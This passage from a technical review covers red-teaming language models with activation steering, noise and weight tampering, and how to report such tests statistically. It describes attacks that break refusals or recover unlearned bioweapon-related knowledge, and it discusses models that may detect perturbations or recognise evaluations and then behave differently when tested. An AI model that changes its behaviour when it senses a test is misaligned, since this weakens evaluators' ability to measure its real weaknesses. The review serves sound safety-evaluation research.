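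The tester can also split the vector by meaning. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* built a vector from 270 pairs that contrast an automated grader with a human evaluator. Steering towards the automated grader made the model more misaligned in scenarios about murder and corporate espionage, but slightly less misaligned in the blackmail scenario.

In a comment on the post, a reader split the vector into an evaluator part (who does the grading) and a criterion part (what they grade on). The unsteered model scored 19 on a measure of power-seeking. The original vector raised this to 33, the evaluator part to 42 and Gaussian noise to 24, while the criterion part lowered it to 13. This suggests that the evaluator part caused the increase and the criterion part partly offset it. The reader describes the work as rushed, and small differences in these scores mean little because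 noise alone raised the score by five points.

Another check uses prompts that the model doesn't recognise as tests. If a vector works by removing recognition, it should have little effect where there is none to remove. With $B$ as the rate of misaligned behaviour, the relevant quantity is

$$\Delta = \big[B_{\text{test}}(v) - B_{\text{test}}(0)\big] - \big[B_{\text{real}}(v) - B_{\text{real}}(0)\big]$$

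Suppose a vector raises misaligned behaviour from 0 to 8% on contrived scenarios and from 0 to 1% on realistic ones. Then $\Delta$ is 7 points, which supports the explanation based on awareness. If the rate rises to 8% on both, the vector is raising it in some other way. The realistic scenarios need to be as tempting as the contrived ones, or the model may behave well on them just because it is less tempted. Real coding transcripts like those Anthropic examined could be a starting point, since the model showed signs of awareness in few of them.

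A vector's effect may also depend on wording. *SteerCheck* cites earlier findings that steering vectors are brittle when prompts change, and that changing only the source of the activations can make steering work or fail. To check for this, a tester can rebuild the vector from reworded pairs and apply it to reworded test items. If only one wording of "testing versus conversation" increases misuse, the effect probably comes from that wording rather than from awareness in general.

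Finally, the model may notice the steering. *Steering Awareness* (2025) tests whether models can detect when a concept has been injected into their activations. As controls, it uses 50 noise vectors per model, scaled to the length of the concept vectors, for which the model should report no injection. When the system prompt suggested a different concept, the detection rate was 70% at a strength of 2 and 84% at 16. If a model can detect a vector meant to suppress evaluation awareness, the steering could itself be a sign that it is being tested.

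## Whether internal perturbations predict failures on ordinary inputs

A failure in the perturbed state $h+\delta$ affects users of a closed model only if some text can also cause it, which depends partly on which internal states text can produce. The remaining question is statistical, namely whether models that fail under perturbation also tend to fail under prompt attacks.

### States that no prompt produces

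Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that almost no steered state exactly matches a state that a prompt could produce. A model has a finite vocabulary and a limited context window, so there are finitely many possible prompts, and each produces one activation at a given layer and token. These activations are scattered points in a continuous space, and a steering vector would have to move the model from one point exactly onto another to produce a match.

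For two prompts, the proof considers the squared distance between the first prompt's steered activation and the second prompt's natural one, as a function of the model's weights $\theta$:

$$g(\theta) = \big\lVert h_2(\theta) - \big(h_1(\theta) + v(\theta)\big)\big\rVert^2$$

If the model's components are smooth enough, $g$ equals its own Taylor series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of probability zero. Finding one setting of the weights where $g$ isn't zero therefore shows that $g$ is nonzero with probability one when the weights are random. An earlier result extends this conclusion to trained weights.

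The proof covers random vectors and the usual steering vectors, which are computed as differences between average activations. Mishra and colleagues also consider a vector chosen to reproduce another prompt's activation exactly at one token. If the tester keeps adding that vector, the activations almost surely stop matching at the next token.

The argument treats activations as real numbers, but computers round them. A vector with 4,096 entries of 16 bits each can take at most $2^{65{,}536} \approx 10^{19{,}728}$ values. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows more 4,000-token prompts than that, so some prompts must share an activation. That doesn't guarantee that any prompt produces the activation a tester has chosen. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't cover rounding, but their experiments gave the same result on a model rounded to 4 bits.

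Those experiments used an algorithm that tries to work backwards from activations to prompts in three small models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. It tries every token in the first position until one reproduces the activation there, then moves on to the next position. It recovered the original prompts from clean activations, but found no match for steered activations, even at the first token. The closest tokens usually spelled out the original prompt, which the model answered as it does without steering.

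The proof concerns only exact matches, which limits what evaluators can conclude from it. It applies equally to a perturbation a billionth as long as the activation, which would hardly ever change an answer. An unreachable state can still lie very close to one that a prompt produces, and Mishra and colleagues leave the question of closeness to future work. Different states can also lead to the same harmful answer, so a prompt can cause the same failure without reproducing the perturbed state.

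One of their comparisons gives a better reason for caution. They forced models to begin their answers with "Here", which requires no change to the activations. This raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's compliance with harmful requests from 4% to 93%, and steering raised it to 99%. In a version of the model with latent adversarial training, forcing "Here" left compliance at 0%, but steering still raised it to 91%. A tester who relied on steering would have greatly overestimated how easily forcing "Here" breaks the second model. Other prompts may still get harmful answers from it, as Sheshadri and colleagues found with their own model.

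### When an unreachable state still matters

If a model's weights are public, anyone can add a vector to its activations, so the objection no longer holds. Mishra and colleagues agree that steering is a real risk for such models. According to Che and colleagues, Meta's reported safety testing before the release of Llama 2 and Llama 3 didn't include attacks on weights or activations. However, fine-tuning did more damage than embedding attacks in TamperBench, so it is usually the better test of what an attacker with the weights could achieve.

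For closed models, a tester might appeal to a safety margin. Suppose every prompt that anyone could send produces an activation within distance $r$ of the clean one. Then a model that behaves well under every perturbation up to length $r$ also behaves well on every prompt:

$$\max_{x \in X} \text{harm}(x) \;\le\; \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le r} \text{harm}(h+\delta)$$

Guaranteeing that a model won't fail on ordinary prompts requires perturbing the activations at a point through which all information from the prompt passes, such as every token's activation at one layer, and allowing a very large perturbation size $r$. In GPT-2, activations from unrelated prompts lie about 0.7 activation lengths apart, so perturbations of 6% of the activation length cover only a small part of the space that prompts can reach. A model is unlikely to withstand every perturbation of 70%, because one that large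 can replace one request with another. Testers therefore can't get a guarantee this way and have to measure whether models that resist smaller perturbations also tend to fail less on prompts.

### An experiment with 65 models

Che and colleagues ran the main test of whether internal perturbations predict failures on ordinary inputs. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to lose hazardous biology knowledge, using eight unlearning methods. They saved eight versions of the model from each training run and added one public model, for a total of 65. They attacked every model in 11 ways and measured how much each attack raised the model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the WMDP benchmark.

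Five of the attacks changed only the prompt. Four of them were automatic searches: GCG, AutoPrompt, PAIR, and BEAST, which searches for tokens without using gradients. Sheshadri and colleagues also used the first three. The fifth attack was a handwritten introduction presenting the questions as part of an answer key that experts had checked.

The other six attacks tampered with the model. Two searched for perturbations of limited length, one at the embeddings and one at layer 5. One pruned 15% of the weights. The last three fine-tuned the model, one on ordinary Wikipedia text and two on biology papers. Of the two that used biology papers, one updated all the weights and the other trained only a small set of added weights (LoRA). Che and colleagues designed every attack to work across many questions to guard against answer forcing.

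They also scored how well each model had unlearned:

$$S = \frac{\text{loss of WMDP-Bio accuracy} - \text{loss of general ability}}{\text{original WMDP-Bio accuracy} - \text{chance}}$$

For example, representation rerouting lowered accuracy on WMDP-Bio from 0.70 to 0.26 and general ability by about 0.01. Chance is 0.25, so the score is $(0.44 - 0.01)/0.45 \approx 0.96$. The score served as a weight in the analysis, so models that had unlearned little or could barely write had little influence. For the best version from each method, accuracy on WMDP-Bio was as follows:

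| Unlearning method | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.17 |
| Random misdirection (RMU) | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.84 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 0.73 |
| Representation noising | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.78 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.95 |
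| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.96 |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.09 |
| PullBack & proJect | 31% | 32% | 64% | 0.85 |

Che and colleagues ran a principal component analysis on the results of 11 attacks on 65 models to see how far the attacks measure the same thing. This method looks for a few combined scores that can be used to approximately reconstruct all the results. Three components explained 89% of the variation, so one can infer a good deal about a model's results under some attacks from its results under others. The first component mainly separated fine-tuning on biology papers from the other attacks.

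### Predicting prompt attacks and bounding them

The embedding attacks, latent attacks, fine-tuning on ordinary text, and pruning all did better on models that were more vulnerable to the best of the five prompt attacks. This is evidence that a perturbation can help rank models by their vulnerability to prompts, even if no prompt reproduces the perturbed state.

The better of the two versions of fine-tuning on biology papers raised accuracy at least as much as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models, so it provides an empirical upper estimate of what prompts can recover. The models are unlikely to have simply learned the answers from the papers, because in one variant, a single training step on non-hazardous biology papers raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods.

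The upper estimate is often far too high, though. For representation rerouting, the best tampering attack reached 66% accuracy, while the best prompt attack reached 28%, barely above chance. The 64 of 65 result also doesn't apply to the embedding and latent attacks, which correlated with prompt attacks but didn't reliably exceed them.

Che and colleagues then tried an attack from AISI that most of the team couldn't see. The correlations were weaker, and only those for pruning and fine-tuning on ordinary text remained clear. The two attacks that perturb embeddings or activations therefore lost most of their predictive value on the test that best resembles an unforeseen attack. Fine-tuning on biology papers still matched or exceeded the AISI attack on 60 of the 65 models.

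The results also didn't carry over well to a different task. AISI has its own test of hazardous biology, and scores on it correlate with WMDP-Bio scores at 0.64. After Che and colleagues accounted for this correlation, the success of most tampering attacks on WMDP-Bio was a poor predictor of scores on the AISI test.

Tampering attacks can add information for an evaluator who already runs prompt attacks. Che and colleagues predicted each model's worst result under prompt attacks from its results under four other attacks. Allowing tampering attacks among the four raised the correlation between predicted and actual results from 0.77 to 0.83. If both figures are correlation coefficients, the share of variation explained rose from 59% to 69%. In a similar test with three predictors, the most accurate combination was BEAST, PAIR and the embedding attack.

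Part of this gain may come from having more combinations to choose from. Both figures describe the best set of attacks, and the larger pool includes every set in the smaller one, so its best result can't be worse. There are only five ways to choose four predictors from the five prompt attacks, but 330 once the six tampering attacks are added. Che and colleagues think the gain is more likely an underestimate, because the prompt attacks in the study resemble one another more than a new attack would resemble any of them. The two most effective, GCG and AutoPrompt, correlate at 0.88. Tampering gave no consistent improvement in predicting the average prompt attack instead of the worst one.

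### How far the result extends

All 65 models derive from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and 64 of them come from eight training runs. Successive versions from one run resemble each other, so the evidence is closer to eight data points than to 65. Che and colleagues acknowledge that the points aren't independent, and they don't treat their p-values as formal tests.

The measure of success could also produce some correlation by itself. Every attack can gain more on a version that scores 26% than on one that still scores 65%, which has little knowledge left to recover. Weighting by unlearning score reduces this effect but may not remove it. Comparing only models with similar accuracy before the attack would be a cleaner test.

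The experiment on refusals is more relevant to most perturbation tests, but it is much smaller. Che and colleagues attacked nine existing models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, eight of them trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply. They found no clear correlation between the success of tampering attacks and the success of the best of the same five kinds of prompt attack. With nine models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be significant at the 5% level, so the study could easily have missed a moderate one. The success of tampering did correlate with that of Cascade, a private multi-turn attack from Haize Labs.

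No published study appears to have repeated the prediction test on another model family. Hossain and colleagues tested Llama, Qwen and Mistral models in TamperBench but didn't report whether tampering results predict how models respond to prompt attacks. One of their findings suggests that results from Llama may not transfer to other model families. After malicious tampering, Qwen3 models with safety and instruction training were generally less harmful than their base models, which lack that training. Among Llama 3 models, the base models were generally less harmful.

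Mishra and colleagues' comparison of seven models from three families can't replace a replication. Steering succeeded on 91 to 100% of requests in every model, while forcing "Here" succeeded on 0 to almost 100%, depending on the model. Steering success therefore varied too little to predict which models are vulnerable. A replication should use perturbations weak enough that some models resist them, or record the smallest perturbation that makes each model fail.

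### Judging whether a state is reachable

A tester can't check every prompt, but can estimate how unusual a perturbed state is. One approach is to save activations from many natural prompts at the same layer and measure the distance from the perturbed activation to the nearest one. The distance needs a comparison, such as the distance from a new natural activation to its nearest neighbour:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{nearest distance for } h+\delta}{\text{typical nearest distance for a new natural activation}}$$

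If new natural activations are typically at a distance of 12 from the nearest saved one and the perturbed activation is at a distance of 30, $\rho$ is 2.5. A ratio near 1 is weaker evidence, because a small perturbation hardly changes the distance even if it points in a direction that text never produces. For example, a perpendicular perturbation of length 3 increases a distance of 12 by only 3%, to $\sqrt{12^2 + 3^2} \approx 12.4$.

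Straight-line distance can also mislead because natural activations seem to lie near curved surfaces, or manifolds. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) gives an example in which a model's predictions follow bell curves with different averages. Steering in a straight line from an average of 300 towards 700 took the activations off the curve along which natural ones lie, and by the time the average reached 500, the predictions were much too spread out.

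*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares steering along straight and curved paths on questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Steering along a curve fitted to natural activations gave outputs closer to those of an unperturbed model than steering along a straight path did. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) measures this closeness with naturalness energy, which adds up how far the model's outputs stray from plausible ones along the steering path. A tester could use this measure where the range of natural outputs is known, as with days of the week, but the range of plausible answers to a harmful request is much harder to determine.

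A capability check on a neutral task may provide indirect evidence of whether a perturbed state is natural. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes in its model that ability falls steadily as activations move away from the natural region. But a perturbed state could be unnatural in a way that the task doesn't reveal.

Comparing the perturbation with real rewordings tests its direction as well as its length. The tester rewords each item many times and records how the activation at the last token of the prompt changes. Let $P$ be the projection onto the main directions of these changes. The share of the perturbation that lies within them is

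$$s = \frac{\lVert P\delta\rVert^2}{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}$$

With 50 main directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random perturbation has an $s$ of about 1.2%. If a steering vector has an $s$ of 40% and is no longer than the changes that rewordings cause, it seems much more like a change that a user's input could produce. A user's input could also produce a change with a low $s$, since a jailbreak may move the activations in ways that ordinary rewordings don't.

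The most direct evidence is a prompt that causes the same failure. Mishra and colleagues searched for prompts that would reproduce steered activations by placing up to 64 examples of compliance before a harmful request. With more examples, the activations moved further from the steered ones, but with 32 to 64 examples the model often stopped refusing. Judging these prompts only by how closely they matched the steered activations would have missed that they got past refusals. However, the published answers to these longer prompts are mostly irrelevant to the requests, so it isn't clear how many would have been useful to an attacker.

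A tester can learn little from one failed prompt search, but more from the success rate over many requests. Suppose a small perturbation makes a model comply with 40 of 80 harmful requests. The tester then runs the same prompt search on all 80, with the same number of attempts for each. If the search finds a working prompt for 12 of the 40 requests that the model complied with under perturbation, and for only 3 of the other 40, the perturbation has identified requests that are more vulnerable to prompts. This would test prediction within a single model, which Che and colleagues' comparison between models doesn't do.

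### Models that can detect the perturbation

A model may be able to detect even a perturbation that stays close to natural activations. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) at the AI safety organisation LawZero gave a model two sentences and perturbed its activations on one of them at every layer. They either added Gaussian noise or applied dropout, which sets random entries to zero and enlarges the rest to compensate. They then asked the model which sentence had been perturbed.

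The first version of the study covered four models, and the current one covers eight from six families, with 8 to 36 billion parameters. When the perturbation was strong enough, all eight models located it with an accuracy of about 80% or more, and most reached 100%, compared with 50% by chance.

To check whether the models favoured the perturbed sentence regardless of the question, Fornasiere and colleagues asked easy questions about the sentences' content, such as which one was about animals. For every model, they found a range of perturbation strengths at which it could locate the perturbation and still answer at least 95% of these questions correctly. For most models, they also ruled out that the model was just picking the less probable sentence.

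Detection is harder without a second sentence for comparison. When the researchers showed one sentence and asked whether it had been perturbed, no model said yes to more than 12.6% of clean sentences. At the top of their ranges, most models said yes to at least 66% of sentences with dropout and 96% of those with noise. Olmo3.1-32B rarely said yes, although it was good at choosing between two sentences. A tester who only asks a model whether it has been perturbed could therefore miss information that the model can use in other ways.

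The noise used in safety tests can fall within the range that a model can detect. Llama-3.1-8B could locate noise with a standard deviation between about 0.003 and 0.010 while still answering the easy questions. Shahani and Scheutz broke the same model's refusals with noise that had a standard deviation of 0.007 to 0.0095. The two methods add noise at slightly different places, and Shahani and Scheutz perturbed every token, so the model had no clean sentence for comparison. Still, it may have had some information about the noise.

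A perturbed run is supposed to differ from the clean run only in the state under test. If a model takes noise as a sign of testing, it could behave more cautiously, as it might if it recognised an evaluation in any other way, and the test would understate its weaknesses. The LawZero study doesn't show that this happens. The researchers asked the model about the perturbation, supplied the possible answers in the prompt and read only its next token. They didn't test whether a model notices noise while answering an ordinary question, connects it with an evaluation or changes its behaviour as a result.

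Fornasiere and colleagues are more concerned with training. Some developers use dropout in training but not in deployment, so a model that recognises dropout could learn to behave differently in the two settings. Fornasiere and colleagues noted in the first version of their paper that this signal is relatively easy to remove. Developers can train without dropout, but testers can't run a perturbation test without perturbing the model.

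The tester can compare the perturbation sizes at which detection and failure begin. In separate runs, the tester perturbs one of two sentences in the same way as in the evaluation and asks the model which one was perturbed. If refusals start to fail at a relative size of 0.03 and the model can't locate perturbations below 0.10, detection is an unlikely explanation for the failures. If detection begins first, the tester can add a control perturbation that the model detects equally often but that has no link to refusal. If refusals change by a similar amount under both perturbations, this suggests that the cause is the disturbance itself or the model's detection of it.

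## Reporting results so that they hold across models

Researchers have not agreed on a standard for reporting internal perturbation tests. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) reviews benchmarks for steering vectors and finds that they "remain fragmented across evaluation dimensions and steering methods". One of these benchmarks, AxBench, covers 500 steering targets but checks for side effects only on fluency and instruction following.

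Several groups have proposed parts of a standard. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (2024) called for baselines and for comparisons that work across behaviours. *SteerCheck* sets out a six-step protocol, and *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) offers a five-item checklist. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted voluntary practices for automated benchmarks in general. These include a stage for analysing and reporting results, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026).

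The recommendations below combine these proposals with lessons from weaknesses in published studies. Nobody appears to have tested whether following the recommendations makes results more reliable.

### Show the whole curve

A harmful-compliance rate at one perturbation size depends heavily on the size the tester picked. Shahani and Scheutz ran six noise levels per model but used only one, not always the highest, for each model's statistical comparison. In those comparisons, unsafe answers rose by 13.8 percentage points in Gemma-2 27B, 12.5 in Llama-3.1 8B and 10.0 in Gemma 7B. The largest model therefore looks the most fragile, but at each model's highest noise level it looks the least fragile, with a rise of 13.8 points compared with 30.3 for Llama-3.1 8B and 20.1 for Gemma 7B. Neither ranking is reliable, because the noise ranges were hand-picked.

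The better way to report such a test is with a dose-response curve, which plots the score against the relative size of the perturbation, starting from zero. The curve shows where the behaviour starts to change, how abruptly, and whether it changes back. For example, Qwen2 7B's rate of unsafe answers rose from 18% at σ = 0.00275 to a peak of 26%, then fell to 19% at σ = 0.0035. Someone who saw only the 18% and 19% rates would think the noise level hardly mattered.

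Yuan and Vlachos's experiment shows why readers need the curve even when the main result seems clear. They gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct pairs of statements and asked whether the second followed from the first or contradicted it. The model always answered that the second followed, so it missed all 4,957 contradictions. They built a steering vector from the difference between the model's successes and failures and added it at layer 13 of 16. When they applied the vector to every question at their chosen strength of 1.5, accuracy was 68%, about the same as without steering.

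However, their table of other strengths gives an accuracy of 100% at 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. If that is right, a weaker vector repaired the failure completely. But they write that no strength got the model to catch the contradictions it had missed without ruining its other answers. Perhaps some rows of the table come from runs that applied the vector only to contradictions. Readers can notice this conflict only because the paper reports results for several strengths.

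Publishing the individual results behind the curve also lets readers check the averages. Shahani and Scheutz list the score for every seed, and the 12 scores for Gemma 2B at its lowest noise level average 7.8%, not the 9.9% in their table. This error doesn't affect their main comparison for that model, which uses the highest noise level.

### Compare lost refusals with lost capability

To compare models, a tester can reduce the curves to two numbers per model: the size at which it has lost half its refusals, $\varepsilon_{\text{ref}}$, and the size at which it has lost half its capability on a neutral task, $\varepsilon_{\text{cap}}$. Their ratio is

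$$R = \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{cap}}}{\varepsilon_{\text{ref}}}$$

Take two invented models:

| Model | Half of refusals lost at | Half of capability lost at | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.12 | 0.30 | 2.5 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.44 | 1.1 |

Judged by refusals alone, B is more than three times as robust as A. The ratio also shows that A's refusals are less robust than the rest of the model. Across a wide range of perturbation sizes, from 0.12 to 0.30, A complies with many harmful requests but keeps more than half its capability. B has almost no such range, because its refusals and capability fail at about the same size.

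The ratio can't replace the two sizes, though. A model that loses half its refusals at 0.012 and half its capability at 0.030 also has a ratio of 2.5, but it tolerates perturbations only a tenth as large as A does.

Testers should measure capability relative to guessing. On a test with four options, guessing scores 25% on average, so a model that starts at 75% has lost half its capability when its score falls to 50%, not 37.5%. A refusal should count as lost only if the model gives a coherent harmful answer, because counting gibberish pulls the ratio towards 1. If a model never loses half its refusals within the tested range, the tester can only report an upper limit on the ratio.

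The ratio can be calculated even when a study gives only absolute noise levels, because the length of the activations cancels out if both tests use the same model and the same site. Shahani and Scheutz's figures allow a rough estimate. Their R1-trained Llama model lost half its maths score at about σ = 0.0069, while Llama-3.1 8B Instruct still hadn't lost half its refusals at 0.0095. The ratio is therefore below about 0.73, which would mean that capability fails first. This estimate has the same weaknesses as the earlier comparison of the two models.

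Testers can also hold the damage constant and compare the effects. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) does this for steering methods by searching for strengths that put the coherence score of the answers just above and just below 80, then interpolating to estimate how strongly the model shows the intended trait at 80. A safety tester could borrow TamperBench's limit and report harmful compliance at the perturbation size that reduces a model's capability by 10%. This takes fewer runs than measuring a full curve, but the result may change if the tester allows a 5% or 20% loss instead.

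The neutral task also has to be one where the damage would show. When Yuan and Vlachos applied their vector to a set of questions, the Llama model's accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%. The vector had pushed 298 of 500 answers to "contradiction", so it had changed the model's preferred answer and not its reasoning. Trivia questions would not have shown this, because their answers don't include that word. Yuan and Vlachos therefore recommend neutral tasks that the model already does well and that use the same set of answers.

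SteerCheck found a similar problem with a vector meant to stop models from agreeing with users' mistakes. It used two prompts for each of 64 facts, one where the user is wrong and one where the user is right, and scored two models in two ways. The vector raised all four scores when the user was wrong, but lowered three of the four when the user was right. In those three cases, the vector had probably made the model more likely to contradict users in general.

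The equivalent check for a refusal test is to ask questions with a false premise under the same perturbation. If the model accepts false premises as well as harmful requests, the perturbation has made it more agreeable in general.

### Account for the search over layers

The any-layer rate, which counts a request as broken if it fails at any layer, is especially sensitive to grading errors. Suppose a perturbation has no effect at all, but the grader wrongly marks 5% of answers as harmful. If its errors at 28 layers are independent, the share of requests that appear to fail at least once is

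$$1 - 0.95^{28} \approx 0.76$$

The share is 87% with 40 layers and 98% with 80, so a deeper model looks weaker even if it is equally safe.

Errors at different layers are rarely independent, which lowers these figures. If the model gave the same answer whichever layer was perturbed, a consistent grader would make the same mistake every time, and the share would stay at 5%. If the 28 layers amount to seven independent tests, the share is 30%. The actual share lies between 5% and 76%, and the tester has to measure it.

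Reporting only the worst layer reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose noise breaks 30% of all possible requests at every layer, and the tester samples 100 of them. The measured rate at each layer has a standard error of 4.6 points. If the layers vary independently, the highest of 28 rates will average about 39%, although no layer is worse than any other.

*Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* partly addresses this by also reporting the rates near the worst layer. On its collection of known failures, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct had a rate of 36% at the worst layer, 20% just before it and 30% just after. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, all three rates were 35%. A broad peak is less likely to be a fluke than a narrow one, but neighbouring layers are tested on the same requests, so chance can raise all their rates together.

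A cleaner solution is to choose the layer with one set of requests and measure results with another, as with a pilot. The tester might search all 28 layers with 50 requests, then test only the chosen layer on 150 new ones.

If the tester wants to measure the any-layer rate, they should run the harmless control requests at all 28 layers too. If the grader flags 35% of the harmless requests and 90% of the harmful ones at one or more layers, a large part of the 90% may be grading error.

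The same rule applies to steering strength. SteerCheck adjusts the strength of every vector, including each control, until the KL divergence on neutral text is between 0.09 and 0.11, without using the behaviour scores. Even with this matching, random directions in Qwen3-14B produced on average 26.5% of the tested vector's effect, so comparing the vector only with the clean run would have overstated the effect specific to it.

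### Decide what the error bar covers

An error bar estimates how much a result would change if someone repeated the test. Its size depends on what varies between repeats: the requests, the noise seeds, the direction of the perturbation, the random sampling of words or the grader.

Shahani and Scheutz's error bars measure only the variation caused by the noise. Each model's clean score is identical in all 12 trials, so the seeds had no effect on the clean answers. For Gemma 2B at the highest noise level, the rate of unsafe answers averages 31.4%, with a standard deviation of 2.8 points between seeds. Dividing by $\sqrt{12}$ gives a standard error of 0.8 points. This standard error is right for predicting the effect of new noise on the same requests, but much too small for predicting results on new requests.

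The published scores contain enough information for a rough correction. They are all whole percentages, which suggests that there were 100 requests. If every request had the same 31.4% chance of failing, the rate would vary between seeds by

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.314 \times 0.686}{100}} \approx 4.6 \text{ points}$$

It varied by only 2.8 points. Some requests must therefore fail under almost any noise, while others almost never do. The correlation between two answers to the same request is then about

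$$\rho = 1 - \left(\frac{2.8}{4.6}\right)^2 \approx 0.63$$

Statisticians call such answers clustered. With $n$ requests and $m$ answers to each, the number of independent answers that would carry the same information is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n\,m}{1 + (m-1)\,\rho}$$

For 100 requests and 12 seeds, the 1,200 answers give about as much information as 150 independent ones, and the standard error is 3.8 points instead of 0.8. More seeds would hardly help because the test would still include only 100 requests. Even 1,000 seeds would only reduce the standard error to about 3.7 points. The increase in unsafe answers is large enough to remain clear with the larger standard error, but a smaller effect might not be.

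*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for ordinary benchmarks. It separates a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its "generalized" accuracy on the wider population of questions that the set represents. NIST, which published the work, notes that evaluators may not make clear which they mean. Keller and colleagues recommend mixed models, a type of regression that estimates how hard each question is and how much of the variation comes from each source.

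A simpler calculation also works when only the items and seeds vary. The tester averages the perturbed scores for each item over all seeds and subtracts the item's clean score, which leaves one difference $d_i$ per item. The standard error of the average effect is then

$$\text{SE} = \frac{\text{SD}(d_1, \dots, d_n)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

If several items are rewordings of one request, the tester should average those first and treat them as one item.

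The uncertainty from the choice of direction needs separate treatment, because a tester usually applies the same direction to every item. Suppose five random directions raise harmful compliance by 2, 4, 10, 18 and 26 points. The average is 12, the standard deviation is 10 and the standard error is $10/\sqrt{5} \approx 4.5$ points. Adding thousands of items would not reduce that standard error. AISI's bookshelf vector unexpectedly changed GLM-5's blackmail rate, which shows how much a result from a single direction can mislead.

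Control directions can also be less independent of the tested vector than they seem. SteerCheck built one set of controls by randomly reversing the differences between contrastive pairs before averaging them, which should remove the shared concept. But a quarter of these controls had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the original vector. Four of 320 had a larger effect than the original, and all four had a similarity above 0.8. Because these four were nearly copies of the original, their success is weak evidence about unrelated directions. Testers should therefore publish each control's similarity to the tested vector alongside its effect.

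Grading errors shift the result itself, and more data won't remove them. If the grader flags a share $a$ of truly harmful answers and a share $b$ of harmless ones, the tester can estimate the true rate from the share it flags overall:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{flagged} - b}{a - b}$$

With $a = 0.85$ and $b = 0.05$, a flagged share of 30% corresponds to a true rate of about 31%. If $b$ is instead 0.20 on perturbed answers because the grader misreads garbled text, the same flagged share corresponds to a true rate of only about 15%. The tester therefore has to measure both error rates on hand-labelled answers from perturbed runs as well as clean ones.

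SteerCheck shows what to do when an automatic judge is too unreliable. Its plan required the judge to reach an F1 score of at least 0.80 against human labels, where F1 penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The judge scored 0.56, so the researchers used its results only descriptively and based their conclusions about written answers on ratings from three people.

### Test whether the answers changed

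*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) proposes a test that separates the effect of a perturbation from the randomness of sampling. The test was designed for models that can be accessed only through prompts and answers, but it would also work for internal perturbations because it needs only the answers.

The tester samples $k$ clean answers and $k$ perturbed ones, and a separate model converts each answer into a vector that represents its meaning. The tester then measures how similar the clean answers are to one another and how similar they are to the perturbed answers. If the two sets of similarities differ, the perturbation may have had an effect. To estimate how often chance would produce such a difference, the tester shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and repeats the comparison each time. The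 p-value comes from the share of shuffles with a difference at least as large as the observed one.

This tests for any change in meaning, whether or not the change is harmful. A model that goes from a short refusal to a long apology could give a significant result, while a model that complies once in 50 answers might not. The test is useful for finding the smallest perturbation that has any effect, but the tester still needs to grade the answers for harm.

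Testing many settings also produces false positives. With 8 layers, 5 sizes and 3 types of perturbation there are 120 settings, and at the usual 5% threshold about six would look significant even if no perturbation had any effect. SteerCheck corrects for this with the Holm method, which orders the p-values from smallest to largest. The smallest must be below 0.05/120, or about 0.0004, the next below 0.05/119, and so on, stopping at the first that fails. Reaching such a low p-value takes at least 2,399 shuffles, for the same reason that a rank test needs enough controls.

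SteerCheck ran into this limit. It first compared its vector with 100 controls of each of three types. After correction, the lowest possible p-value was 3/101, or about 3%, so the vector could not have passed the 1% threshold. SteerCheck raised the number of controls to 320 of each type before the main test.

### Separate the average from a forecast

A study of several models can estimate the average effect in models like those, or forecast the effect in a model that nobody has tested. The forecast is much less certain. A random-effects model makes the difference explicit by splitting the measured effect $y_j$ in model $j$ into three parts:

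$$y_j = \mu + u_j + e_j$$

Here $\mu$ is the average effect, $u_j$ is how far model $j$'s true effect differs from that average, and $e_j$ is measurement error. The standard deviation of $u_j$, written $\tau$, measures how much the true effect varies between models.

Suppose a perturbation raises harmful compliance by an average of 12 points in eight independent models, with a standard error of 3 and a spread $\tau$ of 8. The 95% confidence interval for the average is

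$$12 \pm 2.36 \times 3 \approx 5 \text{ to } 19$$

The prediction interval for the true effect in one new model has to include the spread as well:

$$12 \pm 2.45 \times \sqrt{8^2 + 3^2} \approx -9 \text{ to } 33$$

The multipliers come from the t-distribution and are larger than the usual 1.96 because there are only eight models. The average effect is clearly above zero, but in a new model the perturbation could have no effect, make the model safer, or do almost three times the average damage. Testing 80 models instead of eight would narrow the confidence interval to about 10 to 14, but the prediction interval would still run from about −4 to 28 because the effect itself differs between models.

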